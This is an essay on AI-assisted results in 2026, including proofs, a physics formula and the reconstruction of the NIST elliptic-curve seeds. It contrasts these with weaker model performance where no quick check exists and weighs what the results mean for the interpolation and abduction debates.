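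Chip.pl's *Claude rzuca wyzwanie matematyce* (2026) outlines the construction. It uses larger and larger finite-dimensional spaces and nilpotent operators, which turn every vector into zero if applied enough times. For example, the operator that turns $(a, b, c)$ into $(0, a, b)$ gives $(0, 0, 0)$ after three applications. The construction joins these stages together, with small adjustments that make it possible to take an infinite-dimensional limit.

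Guessing from similar cases would have been risky here. Every operator on a complex space with a finite number of dimensions above one has an invariant subspace of this kind, which suggests the wrong answer. By the 1980s, Per Enflo and Charles Read had built operators without such subspaces on other infinite-dimensional spaces, which suggests the right answer. But in 2023 Enflo himself posted a 13-page paper wrongly arguing that the subspace always exists for Hilbert spaces.

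### What the AI contributed in other proofs

Some of 2026's results are easier to explain as fast searching. In July, Anthropic's Fable model disproved the Jacobian conjecture, which held that polynomial functions of a certain kind can always be reversed, by finding a single counterexample. The mathematician Andrew Blumberg was unimpressed, pointing out in The Week's *Mathematicians are buzzing about AI’s solution to a math mystery* that there are a great many polynomials and that machines can check them more easily than people can.

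This doesn't explain the proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture. The conjecture says that if the value of a low-degree polynomial varies enough, at least one of its inputs must have a large influence on it. It implies that quantum computers can't be exponentially faster on problems without special structure, at least when speed is measured by how many times they consult the input. Examples alone can't prove a statement about all such polynomials. Root.cz's *Důkaz významné matematické domněnky o kvantových počítačích nalezen s pomocí AI* (2026) reports that a system built by the company Physical Superintelligence, using an Anthropic model, found a complete proof on its third day. The proof built on work by Shachar Lovett, Jiapeng Zhang and David Reimer, but its key step was a new inequality, which the system derived by pairing up the inputs in a special way.

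A result about gluons, the particles that hold atomic nuclei together, came from a guess followed by a proof. According to OpenAI, physicists had worked out the simplest cases by hand, and GPT-5.2 Pro found a pattern in them and proposed a general formula. The formula was extrapolated from known cases and could easily have been wrong. An internal OpenAI model then proved it in 12 hours. Harvard Gazette's *Can a chatbot be a co-author?* (2026) adds that people chose the problem and spent a week checking the solution by hand.

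A proof can also establish that something is true before anyone understands why. In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. They released the proof as 17 million lines of code for a proof checker. The mathematician Alex Kontorovich says he doesn't yet understand it, but that the computer is "way pickier than I am" (Associated Press, *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems*). Anthropic has since used Claude to cut the proof to 76,000 lines (Mowshowitz 2026, *AI #196*).

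### Where the seeds came from

Models have also uncovered a forgotten fact. Many secure internet connections rely on elliptic curves that the US standards agency NIST adopted in 2000. Each curve depends on a 160-bit number called a seed. The National Security Agency supplied the seeds without explaining them, and some people suspected that it had chosen them to create a secret weakness. According to Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026), the best lead came from Jerry Solinas, who had worked at the agency and recalled that the seeds were made by scrambling a joke such as "Give Bob and Jerry a raise".

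An Anthropic employee asked an internal Claude model to find out how the seeds arose, and gave it no hints. According to Infobae's *Un modelo de Claude resolvió en 30 minutos un misterio* (2026), the model set the joke aside, supposed that the original program had used an ordinary random number generator from the 1990s, and compared 34 combinations of such generators with the published seeds. In several seeds, the leading bits of each 32-bit block were always zero, which is typical of one generator in the standard libraries of the C programming language. Anthropic put the odds of this happening by chance at one in 5,810. Allowing for 34 attempts raises the probability to about 0.6%.

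Claude then reconstructed the generator's internal state and ran the generator backwards to its starting values, which were clock times between May 1997 and April 1998.

Valsorda (2026), in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, confirmed the answer by writing his own version of the procedure. The seed of the most widely used curve is the 1,842nd block of 20 bytes that the generator produces when started with the time 01:52:34 UTC on 16 August 1997. Even if we count the first 10,000 blocks for every second of 1997 and 1998, there are only about 600 billion candidates, so the chance that an arbitrary 160-bit number would be among them by coincidence is about one in $10^{36}$.

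The procedure also leaves too little choice for the kind of backdoor that people had feared. That backdoor would have required about 70 bits of freedom, and Valsorda estimates that picking the time and the block gives barely 30. Nobody has explained why about half of the valid seeds that the procedure generates never appeared in the standard.

Claude was reasoning from an effect to its cause, which is abduction in Peirce's sense. Programmers have long used the clock to seed random number generators, so Claude didn't have to invent a new concept, and this isn't the leap Zahavy has in mind. But it had to avoid a false premise in the published record, Solinas's recollection. People who trusted that recollection spent years looking for a sentence that never existed.

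### Fields without a quick check

The same models do much worse when there is no quick way to check an answer. In *TASTE* (August 2026), Baig, Joren and Benton asked models to choose the better AI safety research proposal in each of 92 pairs that experts had already judged. The best model agreed with the experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people and 50% for chance. Sarah Wang reran the test in November for her report *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*. Two newer models scored near chance, and GPT-6.2 Astra, which had supplied the main ideas for the spanning tree algorithm, scored below it.

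The test has only 92 pairs, so the margin of error is about ten percentage points either way, too large to show that the newer models are worse than the older ones. It also measures agreement with experts, who may be wrong about which proposals would succeed. Still, these scores show no progress like that in mathematics.

Slow feedback doesn't always hold models back, though. On the forecasting site Metaculus, ten professional forecasters competed with the ten best bots on questions from May to August 2026. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Ben Wilson, December 2026) reports a statistical tie, with the professionals ahead by 0.26 points per question. The gap had been 20 points in spring 2025. Nobody can check a forecast when a model makes it, but every question eventually gets a definite answer, which research proposals rarely do. Developers can also test their systems on thousands of past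 questions. And many forecasts depend on how often similar things happened before, which suits a system that guesses from similar cases.

Hypotheses drawn from scientific papers are closer to Swanson's problem, but there is less evidence on them. In 2025, Google gave its "AI co-scientist", a group of Gemini agents that propose and criticise ideas, a question about how certain pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria. Its top suggestion was that the DNA borrows tails from different viruses. José Penadés's team at Imperial College London had already confirmed this in experiments but had not yet published it. But the system had access to a 2023 paper by the same team, which reported that these pieces of DNA take virus tails. Penadés told New Scientist that everything had already been published, but in separate pieces. The result is therefore a fair example of Swanson's method, but less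 surprising than it first seemed.

A larger test suggests that models' ideas look better than they turn out to be. In *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), Si, Hashimoto and Yang assigned 43 researchers each an idea about language models that came from either a model or another expert. Each researcher spent over 100 hours carrying out the idea. Reviewers had earlier rated the models' ideas as more novel. After seeing the results, they lowered their ratings of the models' ideas much more than those of the experts' ideas. The models date from 2024, so newer ones may do better.

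### Model, search and checker

Some arithmetic shows why the check matters so much. Suppose that one in every 1,000 ideas a model produces is right. If a judge accepts right ideas with probability $c$ and wrong ones with probability $f$, the share of accepted ideas that are right is

$$\frac{pc}{pc + (1-p)f},$$

where $p$ is 0.001. A judge that is right 60% of the time ($c = 0.6$, $f = 0.4$) raises the share only from 0.1% to 0.15%. A proof checker that never accepts a wrong proof raises it to 100%. The model can then simply keep trying, and 3,000 independent attempts have a 95% chance of including at least one that works.

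Random guessing would almost never work, however. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{5000}$ possible texts of 1,000 tokens, and almost none of them proves anything. The model raises the chance of success from practically zero to a level where a search can succeed. The seeds took only 34 guesses, so most of the credit should go to the choice of what to try. At the other extreme, Alpöge said that his work with AI had produced more than 250,000 pages. Dividing the credit precisely would require knowing how many attempts failed, and on how many other problems, but announcements of successes rarely include these numbers.

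Checkers can also improve the models themselves, because developers can reward a model during training for each proof that passes. Some of what looks like the model's own ability may therefore have come from earlier checking.

The 2026 results refute the claim that models can only return conclusions someone has already written down. They also show that a model can reach true conclusions without learning only from true statements. These models were trained on text that contains failed proofs and popular errors, and any of their guesses may have been partly false. The proofs are correct because every step is valid, however the model came up with it.

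Defenders of the interpolation view have two good replies. First, Chollet always allowed for models inside a search process, and many of these systems were built that way. Second, so many proofs already exist that a new one may be close to several old ones. But there is no agreed way to measure how far a proof is from its nearest neighbours. Bonnasse-Gahot measured such distances for images and used them to predict a classifier's errors. Without a similar measure for proofs, defenders can describe any success as interpolation after the fact, and their view no longer predicts what models will fail to do.

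The Aaronson–Ambainis proof raises a different problem for Zahavy's argument. He accepted from the start that models can deduce, so a proof alone doesn't refute him. But he also holds that mathematics needs its own abductive leaps. If the new inequality behind the proof was such a leap, a model has made one. If it wasn't, models can settle major open problems without such leaps, and the ability he thinks they lack matters less than he suggests.

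His argument is really about physics, which remains a harder test. Matt Pines, the head of Physical Superintelligence, points out in UA.News' *AI at PSI helped solve an 18-year quantum computing problem* that conclusions in physics, unlike those in mathematics, need experiments to confirm them. Einstein completed general relativity in 1915, but astronomers did not measure the bending of starlight it predicted until 1919.
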